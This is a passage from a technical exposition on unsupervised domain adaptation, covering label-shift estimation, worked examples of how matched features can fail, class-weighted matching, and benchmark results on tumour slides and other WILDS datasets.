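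With more than two classes the calculation becomes a system of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source cases with prediction $i$ and true class $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of target cases with prediction $i$. The weights satisfy $Cw=\mu$. In the example this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.10\\0.05&0.40\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\1.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.34\\0.66\end{pmatrix}.$$

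BBSE needs a sample of predictions on the target and labelled source data, some of which the modeller must hold out from training to estimate $C$. Lipton and colleagues assume label shift, meaning that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains. They also assume that every class in the target appears in the source and that $C$ is invertible, which in the two-class case means that the classifier predicts the positive class at different rates for actual positives and actual negatives.

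The classifier does not have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. With 3,000 target cases, the estimate of 20% has a 95% margin of about 2.4 percentage points if the rates of 90% and 20% are known exactly. If the classifier flagged 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, the margin would be about 18 points, because the calculation divides by 0.10 instead of 0.70. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound falls in proportion to $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, grows as $C$ gets closer to being non-invertible, and does not include the input dimension.

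Comparing predictions is also a good way to detect label shift. On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from the source data. A test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a kernel test on the images, as one might expect, since kernel tests lose power in high dimensions. On large samples, BBSE also estimated the weights more accurately than a kernel method, which could not run on more than about 8,000 cases. But they created every shift by resampling a single dataset, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. These experiments do not show how the method performs when the assumption is only roughly right.

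### When label shift is false

Suppose that half of the target cases are still positive, but a new scanner produces fainter images, so the classifier flags only 50% of positives and 18% of negatives. It again flags 34% of all cases, so BBSE again estimates that 20% are positive, and the modeller retrains with weights of 0.4 and 1.6. The new model is even less likely to flag a patient, although the old one already missed half of the sick patients.

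The flagged share alone cannot reveal this mistake if it lies between 20% and 90%, because any value in that range fits some proportion of positives. A share outside the range is a warning. If the classifier flagged 15% of 3,000 target cases, the formula would give −7% positives, and sampling error could not plausibly explain a share that far below 20%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, which keeps training stable but removes the warning.

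For a better check, they propose weighting the source cases by the estimated $w$ and measuring the MMD between their features and the target's. Under label shift, the distance should be no larger than sampling error would produce. The fainter scans would probably fail this check if the features capture brightness. Passing is less conclusive than failing, because a change in the features within each class can look like a change in class proportions.

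Le, Do and colleagues (2021), in *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance*, object that the label shift assumption is too restrictive for most adaptation problems. Under label shift, the source and target are mixtures of the same class distributions, so they cover the same inputs. The X-rays of Zech and colleagues cannot meet this assumption, because a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the images. BBSE might still work there, since its formula needs only that the classifier flag the same fraction of each class at both hospitals. But there is little reason to expect that when the hospitals' images differ so much.

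Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, weaken the assumption to require only that some representation of the input has the same distribution within each class in both domains. They add estimated class weights to existing feature-matching algorithms, so that training compares the target with a reweighted source. In the example, the reweighted source has 20% positives and a flagged share of 34%, like the target, so matching no longer favours false positives. They report improvements over the unweighted algorithms, with the largest when the class proportions differ greatly.

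*Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) applies a similar idea to segmentation, where the class proportions are the shares of pixels in each class. It estimates them by finding the mixture of the source's class averages that comes closest to the average target feature. The estimate is consistent if the features within each class already match, but the matching relies on the estimated proportions. The method therefore alternates between estimating the proportions and matching the features, and a poor starting point can make both worse.

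Transport methods need a comparable assumption. *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) allows class proportions to change, but assumes that source features of the same class form one cluster and that the transport map sends each class to its counterpart in the target. The second condition typically holds when each class moves only a short distance. In the example with reversed labels, the map that moves the features least sends each class to the wrong one, and the unlabelled target inputs are the same as they would be if that match were correct.

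## Why matched features can still fail

A network can give two domains identical feature distributions, classify the source perfectly and still be wrong about every target example. A matching penalty compares the features of all examples together, regardless of class, so it can be zero even if the source's positives coincide with the target's negatives. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of this failure.

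### A perfect match with every target label wrong

The source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below it. The target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above it. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either domain.

Now suppose that the feature extractor is

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0,\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

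It moves the source right by 1 and the target left by 1, so the features of both domains are uniform on (0, 1). MMD, Wasserstein distance, energy distance and any other distance between them are zero. But the source features have label 1 above ½, and the target features have label 1 below ½. At every feature value, a prediction that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. So for every classifier $h$ on these features,

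$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)=1.$$

Training selects the classifier that predicts 1 above ½, because it has no source error, but it mislabels every target input. Without adaptation, a threshold at −½ on the raw inputs would label every target input 1 and be right half the time.

A different extractor, $\tfrac32-|x-\tfrac12|$, would have worked. It folds the line at ½, sending a source input $x$ to $x+1$ and a target input $x$ to $2-x$. The features again match exactly, but now label 1 is above ½ in both domains. The shift and the fold both allow zero source error at zero distance, so the training objective does not favor the fold. JDOT, a transport method that matches inputs and labels together, would select the wrong pairing, because the shift pairs points at an average squared distance of 4, compared with 4.33 for the fold.

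The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues still holds here. If the classifiers are intervals, its three terms (the source error, half the divergence $D$ and the lowest combined error $\lambda$) are:

| Features | Source error | ½D | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, threshold at −½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
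| After the fold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift removes the divergence and raises $\lambda$ by the same amount. Without target labels, a modeller cannot detect the rise, because the shift and the fold have the same source error and the same divergence. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that fixing a feature extractor can never increase the divergence or lower $\lambda$. Fixing it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so there are fewer ways for two classifiers to disagree, but also fewer candidates for a good one.

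Zhao and colleagues give another upper bound, which replaces $\lambda$ with the average disagreement between the two domains' labelling rules. This term is zero under covariate shift. The raw inputs satisfy covariate shift because one interval rule labels both domains. For the shifted features, the two domains' rules disagree everywhere, so covariate shift no longer holds. An assumption that holds for the inputs may therefore fail for the features a network computes from them.

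### Unequal class proportions

In the interval example, half of each domain is positive. If the proportions differ, exact matching makes some error unavoidable, however well the network pairs the classes. Suppose that 50% of the source and 20% of the target are positive. If the features match exactly, the classifier predicts positive for the same share $q$ of both domains. An error rate is at least the gap between the predicted and the true share of positives, so

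$$R_S(h)\ge|q-0.5|,\qquad R_T(h)\ge|q-0.2|,$$

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\ge|q-0.5|+|q-0.2|\ge 0.30.$$

A classifier with no source error has $q=0.5$, so at least 30% of the target consists of false positives. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* makes the same argument for pictures of cats and dogs, where one class makes up 50% of the source and 25% of the target, so a classifier with no source error has a target error of at least 25%. A perfect classifier would predict different shares in the two domains, so exact matching rules it out.

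Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound. It uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. If $d_{JS}$ is its square root, $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the labels, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the features, then

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2,$$

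provided that the labels differ at least as much as the features do. For exactly matched features and shares of 50% and 20%, the JS divergence between the labels is 0.073, and the bound is about 0.037. That is an eighth of what the short argument gives.

The general JS version also covers features that match only approximately, and it measures the mismatch by the quantity that DANN's domain classifier is designed to reduce. It still holds if each domain has its own feature extractor, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. The short argument can be extended in the same ways. If the total variation distance between the two feature distributions is $t$, the predicted shares differ by at most $t$, and the errors sum to at least $0.30-t$. The main benefit of the JS version is therefore its direct link to adversarial training. Its bounds are too low to be a useful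 guide to the error.

In the interval example, the class proportions are equal, so both lower bounds are zero, but the errors still sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this about their own bound. Equal proportions are therefore necessary for exact matching to succeed without error, but not sufficient.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with somewhat different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than 10 iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern is consistent with closer matching being harmful, but the experiment does not isolate class proportions as the cause.

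### Lost information and missing support

Johansson and colleagues describe a failure that depends on which of two variables a classifier uses. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and a point has label 1 if its vertical coordinate is positive. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and the target fills the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier can predict the source labels perfectly from either one. A classifier trained on the vertical coordinate also predicts the target labels perfectly, but one trained on the horizontal coordinate gets all of them wrong.

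The horizontal coordinate could be a mark on an X-ray that shows which of two scanners took it. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals have pneumonia. The first hospital sends the patients with pneumonia to scanner A and everyone else to scanner B, and the second does the reverse. Half of the X-rays at each hospital have mark A, so a feature that records only the mark has the same distribution at both. A network that learns to diagnose pneumonia from this feature at the first hospital diagnoses every patient correctly there and none at the second.

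This example satisfies covariate shift, and it has a feature (the vertical coordinate) that matches across domains and predicts both sets of labels perfectly. Johansson and colleagues point out that such a feature must exist for these methods to find the right answer reliably, but that its existence isn't enough. As in the earlier impossibility argument, the available data would be the same if the horizontal coordinate determined the target labels.

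They also object that matching is often stricter than necessary. If the source has examples of everything that occurs in the target, the two domains don't need equal densities. Reweighting can correct for the difference, and a flexible enough classifier may not need the correction. Distances such as MMD measure differences in density, not gaps in coverage. Johansson and colleagues show two pairs of distributions where MMD is smaller for the pair whose source doesn't cover all of the target.

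They propose a bound with three terms:

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\text{weighted source error}+\text{support gap}+\eta.$$

The first term weights each source example by the ratio of target to source density at its features, or by 1 where the source density is below a chosen threshold. The support gap is how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where source examples are too rare. The last term, $\eta$, is the additional target error caused when the extractor merges inputs that need different predictions. For features that record the class perfectly, a change from 50% to 20% positives adds nothing to this bound, whereas the divergence in the earlier bound would add 0.30.

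But $\eta$ depends on target labels, just as $\lambda$ does. In the interval example, the raw inputs have a support gap of 1 and an $\eta$ of 0, and the shift changes the gap to 0 and $\eta$ to 1. Johansson and colleagues suggest a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to retain enough information to rebuild each input. This conflicts with exact matching, because an extractor that loses no information can give the two domains equal feature distributions only if their inputs already have equal distributions. The loss would also penalise the successful fold, since the fold merges pairs of inputs just as the shift does.

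Johansson and colleagues used all ten MNIST digits as the source and removed more and more digits from the target. The source always covered the target, so ordinary training should have done well. DANN's target accuracy fell steadily as they removed digits, and training on the source alone often did better. With digits on photo backgrounds as the target, DANN helped when the class proportions differed only slightly, but as the differences grew, it eventually did no better than source-only training.

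They then kept DANN's features fixed and fitted a new classifier to them with target labels. This classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. So the features still contained the information needed to classify the target, but the classifier trained on the source used it wrongly. Similarly, in the interval example, a classifier fitted to the shifted target features would classify the target perfectly but get every source example wrong.

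### Matching within each class

One remedy is to match the features of source positives with those of target positives, and likewise for negatives. Luo and Ren (2022) prove in *Generalized Label Shift Correction via Minimum Uncertainty Principle* that this makes the two domains' labelling rules disagree less than matching all the features together does. In the example with 50% and 20% positives, if the overall features match exactly, the rules must disagree on at least 30% of cases, because one labels 50% of the same features positive and the other labels 20%. If the features match within each class and the classes do not overlap, the rules agree everywhere.

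The proof compares features that already match within the true classes. In training, the target classes are unknown, so Luo and Ren use the model's own predictions for the target as pseudo-labels. This assumes that the predictions are mostly correct initially. In the interval example after the shift, the source classifier gives pseudo-label 1 to target features above ½. The features within each pseudo-class match the source exactly, so the penalty is zero even though every pseudo-label is wrong.

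The conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) gives its domain classifier each example's features multiplied by the class probabilities predicted for that example. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the JS lower bound also applies to CDAN, because if these products match perfectly across the two domains, each predicted class must have the same share in both.

### Reweighting under generalised label shift

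The class-weighted matching of Tachet des Combes and colleagues rests on an assumption called generalised label shift, which requires some features $Z=g(X)$ to satisfy

$$P_S(Z\mid Y=y)=P_T(Z\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for every class } y.$$

Unlike ordinary label shift, this condition allows images from the two domains to look completely different, as long as the network gives images of the same class similar features. It also allows a perfect classifier when the class proportions differ, which matching the overall feature distributions exactly does not.

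If the assumption holds, each class has the same error rate in both domains. A classifier that misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives in the source domain does the same in the target domain. Its target error is at most 20%, whatever the target's class proportions.

Without target labels, the modeller can only check whether the target features match the reweighted source features, as Lipton and colleagues proposed for ordinary label shift. A match under the correct weights proves the assumption if the feature space also divides into one region per class, each containing all the source and target examples of that class. In the interval example, this condition fails because the shifted source positives and target negatives share a region. Reweighting does not help there, since both classes keep the correct weight of 1 and the classifier still mislabels every target example.

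The algorithm estimates the weights from the network's predictions, using the method of Lipton and colleagues. It starts them at 1 and updates them after each pass through the data. If the network matched the features exactly with no source error before the first update, it would predict 50% positives in a target that has 20%. The estimated weights would then be 1 again, and the mistake would persist. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee convergence to the true weights.

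In practice the weights usually moved in the right direction. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created unequal class proportions by keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. The table gives average target accuracies (%) for digits, VisDA (synthetic objects as source, real images as target) and the 12 tasks of Office-Home, another collection of object images.

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-Home |
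|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.7 | 49.0 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| DANN with estimated class weights | 92.5 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| DANN with true class weights | 94.5 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

On the original datasets, where the class proportions were more similar, the estimated weights added only 1.2 to 2.7 points. Across 100 other digit tasks with randomly chosen subsets of classes, the weighted DANN beat the original DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average. The gains were larger when the class proportions differed more.

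These experiments are better evidence than DANN's decline alone that unequal proportions cause the harm. On the digits with altered proportions, DANN's accuracy again fell after a few passes through the data, but the weighted version kept improving. Using the true weights only in the matching penalty raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while using them only in the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. But these figures are all the best target accuracy reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels. Luo and Ren also object that such methods assume the features will match within each class but do not enforce this.

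### Relaxed matching

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* replaces exact matching with a limit on how much denser the target features may be than the source features:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le 1+\beta\quad\text{for every feature value } z.$$

The modeller has to choose $\beta$ large enough to cover the change in class proportions, but doesn't have to estimate the proportions themselves. In the example, negatives rise from 50% to 80%, a ratio of 1.6, so a perfect classifier's features satisfy the limit if $\beta$ is at least 0.6.

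Relaxing the penalty removes the unavoidable error, but it also allows worse outcomes than exact matching. Suppose the source error is zero. With an exact match, the classifier flags 50% of the target, so its target error ranges from 30%, if it flags all the positives, to 70%, if it flags none of them. With $\beta=0.6$, it can flag anything from 20% to 80% of the target, so its error ranges from zero, if it flags exactly the 20% who are positive, to 100%, if it flags exactly the 80% who are negative.

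The limit therefore relies on an assumption about the target's class proportions, but it can't ensure that examples receive the right labels. The shift in the interval example satisfies the limit for every $\beta\ge0$, because the density ratio is 1 everywhere. The paper acknowledges that a wrong alignment can still satisfy its objective. Success then depends on whether training happens to find a good alignment among those the limit allows.

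### Features that are stable across several sources

A modeller with labelled data from several sources can check which features are stable within each class. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) study these features, which they call conditionally invariant components. A training penalty makes each class's features match across the source domains. The penalty uses true labels, so it avoids the circularity of pseudo-labels.

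In the scanner example, suppose the modeller also has labelled X-rays from a third hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random. Among pneumonia patients, all the X-rays from the first hospital have mark A but only half of those from the third do, so the penalty discourages the network from using the mark. If both source hospitals sent pneumonia patients to scanner A, the penalty would not discourage this, and the network would still fail at the hospital that does the reverse. The method assumes that whatever is stable within each class across the sources is also stable in the target, which could be false given the target labels that the modeller hasn't seen.

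Wu and colleagues combine these features with class weights to handle unequal class proportions. They prove that the target error is at most the sum of the weighted source error, the error in the weights, and a term for how much the features within each class differ between the sources and the target. The last term again depends on target labels, but it is small if the sources are varied enough to reveal every feature that might change.

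The stable features can also help test a network trained by ordinary matching. If a classifier based on them has a target error of at most 10% and disagrees with the matched network on 60% of the target inputs, the matched network must be wrong on at least 50% of those inputs, because the classifier's own mistakes can explain at most 10 points of the disagreement. The modeller can measure the disagreement without labels, but has to assume the 10% bound. Wu and colleagues know of no practical way to check whether matching has found the right features when stable features like these are unavailable.

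Another use is to match new features jointly with the stable ones, in a method called JointDIP. In the scanner example, a stable feature might be a visible sign of pneumonia. The mark and the sign each have the same distribution at the first and second hospitals, but mark A appears with the sign at one and without it at the other. A penalty on the pair detects this reversal, but a penalty on the mark alone does not. Wu and colleagues prove that JointDIP reduces the risk of such reversals under a structural model in which the label influences the inputs.

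Relying only on stable features can reduce accuracy on the target, because a feature that varies among the sources may still be useful there. Wu and colleagues note that methods that do this often perform about as well on the target as on the source, but are often less accurate than ordinary matching when matching succeeds.

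## A test on tumour slides from a new hospital

To check whether breast cancer has spread, pathologists examine stained slices of lymph node under a microscope. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so similar tissue can differ in colour between hospitals. Camelyon17, a collection of slides from five Dutch hospitals, is one of ten datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. The first version of WILDS had only labelled data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets and compared several adaptation methods with ordinary training (ERM).

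### Five hospitals

Each input is a patch of 96 × 96 pixels from a slide. Its label is positive if the central 32 × 32 pixels contain any tumour.

| Hospitals | Use | Labelled patches | Unlabelled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Source | 302,436 | 1,799,247 |
| 4 | Tuning | 34,904 | 600,030 |
| 5 | Target | 85,054, for testing only | 600,030 |

The adaptation methods were trained on the labelled source patches and the 600,030 unlabelled patches from hospital 5. The unlabelled patches come from 90 slides and the test patches come from ten others, so this is a stricter test than Office-31.

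For each method, Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and kept the one with the highest accuracy at hospital 4. They then retrained the network several times with different random seeds. Choosing settings this way requires labels from a hospital that is neither source nor target, which many modellers would not have, though it uses no target labels. The networks were DenseNet-121s, a standard type of image classifier, and did not start from ImageNet weights.

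### Self-training and pre-training

Two of the methods, CORAL and DANN, match features across the domains. This version of CORAL penalises differences in means as well as covariances, so it accounts for a shift in the mean, which the original does not penalise. The other methods use the unlabelled patches without penalising differences between the domains.

In self-training, a network trains on its own pseudo-labels for unlabelled images. Noisy Student works as follows:

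1. A teacher network trains on the labelled source patches.
2. The teacher predicts a label for every target patch.
3. A student network trains on the source patches with their true labels and the target patches with the teacher's labels. Random changes to the patches and to the network's last layer make this task harder.
4. The student becomes the teacher, and steps 2 and 3 run once more.

Two simpler methods, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch, generate new pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training and ignore those with low confidence. FixMatch takes each pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of a patch and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy.

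SwAV is a form of self-supervised pre-training, in which the network first learns from unlabelled images. It is given several altered copies of each target patch and learns to assign them to the same cluster. It is then trained as usual on the labelled source patches.

All these methods use augmentation, which randomly alters training images in ways that should not change their labels. In this test, the changes included flips, rotations, blanked-out squares and shifts in brightness and colour. CORAL and DANN also used augmentation, and ERM ran both with and without it.

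### Accuracy at hospital 5

The table gives mean accuracy (%) on the test patches from hospital 5 and on held-out patches from the source hospitals. SD is the standard deviation over seeds.

| Method | Hospital 5 | SD | Source hospitals | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV pre-training | 91.4 | 2.0 | 92.3 | 0.4 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 1.7 | 93.2 | 0.5 |
| ERM | 82.0 | 7.4 | 90.6 | 1.2 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 6.6 | 90.4 | 0.9 |
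| FixMatch | 71.0 | 4.9 | 91.3 | 1.1 |
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 | 7.2 | 85.8 | 1.9 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 9.2 | 86.9 | 2.2 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 8.2 | 91.3 | 1.3 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With ten seeds, the number WILDS specifies for this dataset, ERM's mean at hospital 5 has a standard error of 2.3 points. CORAL trails ERM by 4.1 points, only 1.3 times the standard error of that difference, so it may be no worse than ERM. Noisy Student's lead of 4.7 points is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The gain from augmentation, DANN's deficit and SwAV's lead are all more than three standard errors, so they are much harder to attribute to chance.

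The spread in scores also matters because a hospital would run one network, not an average of ten. If the scores are roughly normal, about one ERM network in six would score below 75% at hospital 5. Noisy Student and SwAV reduced the standard deviation to about 2 points, which is arguably as useful as their higher mean scores.

Testing networks at other hospitals does not easily reveal which ones will do badly at a new hospital. *WILDS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that the accuracy of networks differing only in their random seeds varied little at the source hospitals and somewhat more at hospital 4, but had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points at hospital 5. Accuracy at hospital 5 was significantly higher when the training data included patches from there, so its slides were not unusually hard. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many types of network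 and found that those with 95% accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained after averaging each type's accuracy over ten training runs.

### Satellite images, poverty maps and reviews

Noisy Student and SwAV did less well on most of the other datasets. One task is to identify the use of land or buildings in satellite images taken after those in the training data, scored by accuracy in the worst of five world regions. Another is to predict the wealth of villages from satellite images of African countries absent from the training data. Its score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. The third is to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews by new reviewers, scored by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

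| Method | Land use (%) | Wealth (correlation) | Reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.8 | 0.49 | 54.2 |
| CORAL | 34.1 | 0.36 | 53.3 |
| DANN | 34.6 | 0.33 | 53.3 |
| Noisy Student | 37.8 | 0.42 | – |
| SwAV pre-training | 36.3 | 0.45 | – |
| ERM with true labels for the unlabelled data | 58.7 | – | 56.4 |

For land use, Noisy Student gained 3 points, but the same images with their true labels added 24. So the images contained useful information that no method extracted without labels. For reviews, even the true labels added only 2.2 points, so adaptation could add little. No method clearly beat ERM on the other four datasets, which contain wildlife camera photos, wheat field photos, molecules and online comments.

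### Why DANN lost on slides and won on sketches

A faulty implementation could explain such poor results, so Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. DANN raised accuracy from ERM's 35.9% to 39.4%, Noisy Student reached 39.7% and FixMatch 50.2%. Only CORAL, at 33.6%, did worse than ERM. The code therefore seems sound, but the two experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain why DANN did better on DomainNet.

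One difference is the kind of shift. A sketch lacks the colour and texture of a photograph, whereas slides from two hospitals differ in subtler ways. The labelled and unlabelled patches also differ in class proportions. Half of the labelled patches contain tumour, but Sagawa and colleagues expect only about 5% of the unlabelled ones to, because they sampled those at random. By the earlier argument about unequal class proportions, a network with exactly matched features and no source errors would label 50% of the unlabelled patches as tumour, including at least 47% of the normal ones. If it mislabelled normal test patches at the same rate, its accuracy on the test set, which is half tumour, would be at most 76%. This limit doesn't strictly apply to DANN or CORAL, because neither matched the features exactly or classified the source perfectly. But closer matching could still have lowered their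 accuracy, and the experiments do not isolate this effect.

Differences in batch normalisation may also have contributed to these results. This step rescales a network's features by their mean and spread within each training batch. CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch normalised labelled and unlabelled patches together, and all four had lower mean accuracy than ERM at hospital 5. Noisy Student and SwAV normalised them separately, and both did better than ERM. Joint normalisation can't be harmful everywhere, because three of the four methods that used it beat ERM on DomainNet.

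Augmentation explains part of the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues note that random colour changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals. Augmentation added 11.2 points to ERM's score at hospital 5, more than SwAV then added, without using any data from that hospital. It required only a correct guess about what might change, which makes it closer to robustness than to adaptation. DANN would have looked about equal to ERM without augmentation (68.4% against 70.8%). But augmentation cannot explain why DANN scored lower than augmented ERM, since both used it.

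The successful methods also depend directly on augmentation, because they train a network to treat altered copies of an image alike. This works only if the alterations resemble the real shift and leave the label unchanged. On the wealth task, augmentation did not help ERM, and neither Noisy Student nor SwAV beat ERM. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation for text or molecules, where suitable techniques are less developed.

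The DomainNet experiment also had an advantage in tuning, because it followed common practice and chose each method's settings with labels from the target, whereas the hospital experiment used labels from hospital 4. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim showed how much this can matter in a large set of experiments in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021). When target labels guided the choice, the adaptation methods differed less in accuracy than earlier work had suggested. Without target labels, the available selection criteria correlated poorly with accuracy, and the resulting loss in accuracy was much larger than the differences between methods. Tuning is therefore a plausible reason for DANN's different results, though ERM's settings were also chosen with labels from hospital 4.

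FixMatch probably failed for another reason. It had the best result on DomainNet but scored 11 points below ERM at hospital 5. Noisy Student, which also uses pseudo-labels and altered copies, beat ERM on both datasets. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels in every batch, as FixMatch does, can reduce accuracy, because a network makes many mistakes early in training and is then trained to repeat them. Noisy Student avoids this by training each teacher fully before using its labels.

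Later methods improved on these results. In *Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023), Yue, Zhang and Sun introduce ICON, which trains a classifier to agree with both the source labels and the clusters in the unlabelled target data. They report that it led the WILDS adaptation leaderboard in late 2023. ICON relies on the target's clusters corresponding to its classes. If the slides at hospital 5 differed more in colour than tumour differs from normal tissue, the clusters would follow colour, and the classifier could learn to separate colours instead of tissue types.

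### Choosing a network without target labels

The selection problem was still unsolved in 2026. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues studied it on five brain-scan tasks and two chest X-ray tasks in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026). For each task they trained nine adaptation methods, including DANN and an MMD penalty, at three strengths, and saved 50 versions of the network from each run. A modeller then had to choose one of these 1,350 candidates without target labels.

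| How the network was chosen | Mean target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 80.7 |
| Best existing criterion without target labels | 81.5 |
| Agreement between methods | 84.5 |
| Target labels | 90.8 |

The best existing criterion, a form of reweighted source error, was only 0.8 points better than source error alone. Xiong and colleagues propose the agreement method in the third row. The modeller uses each of several existing criteria to select one network from every adaptation method, then averages the selected networks' predictions to give each target image a provisional label. The modeller then picks the candidate that agrees best with these labels. If most of the selected networks make the same mistake, the method favours a candidate that makes it too.

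The remaining gap of 6.4 points probably overstates what a better criterion could gain. In the last row, the same labels were used to choose the best of 1,350 networks and to score it, so some of that row's lead is luck, especially on brain datasets with only a few hundred scans. The results at hospital 5 also raise the question of whether ERM would have been the better choice, which can't be settled from these scores because the candidates did not include an unadapted network.

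Training so many candidates is expensive, so Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, try to predict target accuracy before any adaptation. Their score uses the features of a pretrained network. For each target image, let $d_1$ be the distance to the average feature vector of the nearest source class, and let $d_2$ be the distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of

$$\frac{d_2-d_1}{d_2}$$

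over the target images. An image at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.25, and an image halfway between two classes contributes 0. A high score means that most target images clearly resemble one source class.

Across four collections of object images, the score correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of published adaptation methods, compared with 0.37 for MMD. Part of the 0.83 comes from differences between the collections, and within a single collection the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.76. The correlations for individual targets ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, and these are the relevant ones for a modeller with one target and several possible sources and pretrained networks.

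The score relies on the nearest class being the right one. It was weakest on photographs with several objects, where an image can closely resemble the class of an object other than the labelled one. Diniz and colleagues tested only pictures of objects, but medical images could cause the same problem if a scanner affected the features in a similar way to a disease.

### Foundation models and a few target labels

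Newer pretrained networks have raised accuracy on the older benchmarks considerably. In the results that Diniz and colleagues collected for Office-Home, adaptation methods averaged 67.6% over the 12 tasks with a ResNet-50 and 87.8% with the newer Swin-Base. The two averages cover different adaptation methods, so the pretrained network may not account for the whole difference. The paper also cites evidence that no method is consistently best with modern pretrained networks and that adaptation can still lower accuracy.

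Microscopy provides a harder test, because its images look unlike the photographs in most pretraining data. Freitag, Korchevaia and colleagues (2026), in *µMatch*, outlined cell nuclei and other structures in electron microscope images. They started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. With a small labelled block of images, a network trained from scratch scored 0.097 on nuclei, and the best network that started from a foundation model scored 0.456. (The score is 1 if every outline is correct.)

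Foundation models did not make unsupervised adaptation reliable. Freitag and colleagues trained networks on one labelled dataset and then adapted them to others by self-training, which generally worked poorly without target labels. In most cases the best approach was to skip the source dataset and train on the target's unlabelled images together with one small labelled block. Adding the source dataset helped on only two targets. FixMatch again did badly, and for all three kinds of structure it made the network worse than training on the labelled block alone. Freitag and colleagues attribute the poor adaptation to large differences between the datasets and note that other studies had more success where the differences were smaller.

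This agrees with the earlier result on Office-31, where three labelled target images per category improved DAN more than any matching penalty did. A hospital that can pay a pathologist to label even a few slides should probably do that before comparing adaptation methods. The labels would also let it estimate accuracy directly, though only roughly if there are few slides.

### What the score at hospital 5 measures

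SwAV's 91.4% accuracy is an average over test patches from ten slides at one hospital, and half of those patches contain tumour. On an ordinary slide, about 5% of patches do. If the network misclassifies 8.6% of each class, then among 1,000 patches from ordinary slides it flags 46 of the 50 with tumour and 82 of the 950 without. Nearly two-thirds of the patches it flags would be tumour-free, even though its accuracy is still 91.4%.

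The result also applies to a network pre-trained on 600,030 patches from hospital 5. To get the same benefit, a sixth hospital would have to supply its own patches and repeat the pre-training, which took about three days on four graphics processors. Without that, the risk there could be much higher. The benchmark measures $R_T(h)$ for one chosen $T$, and a low value does not limit the risk at other hospitals.

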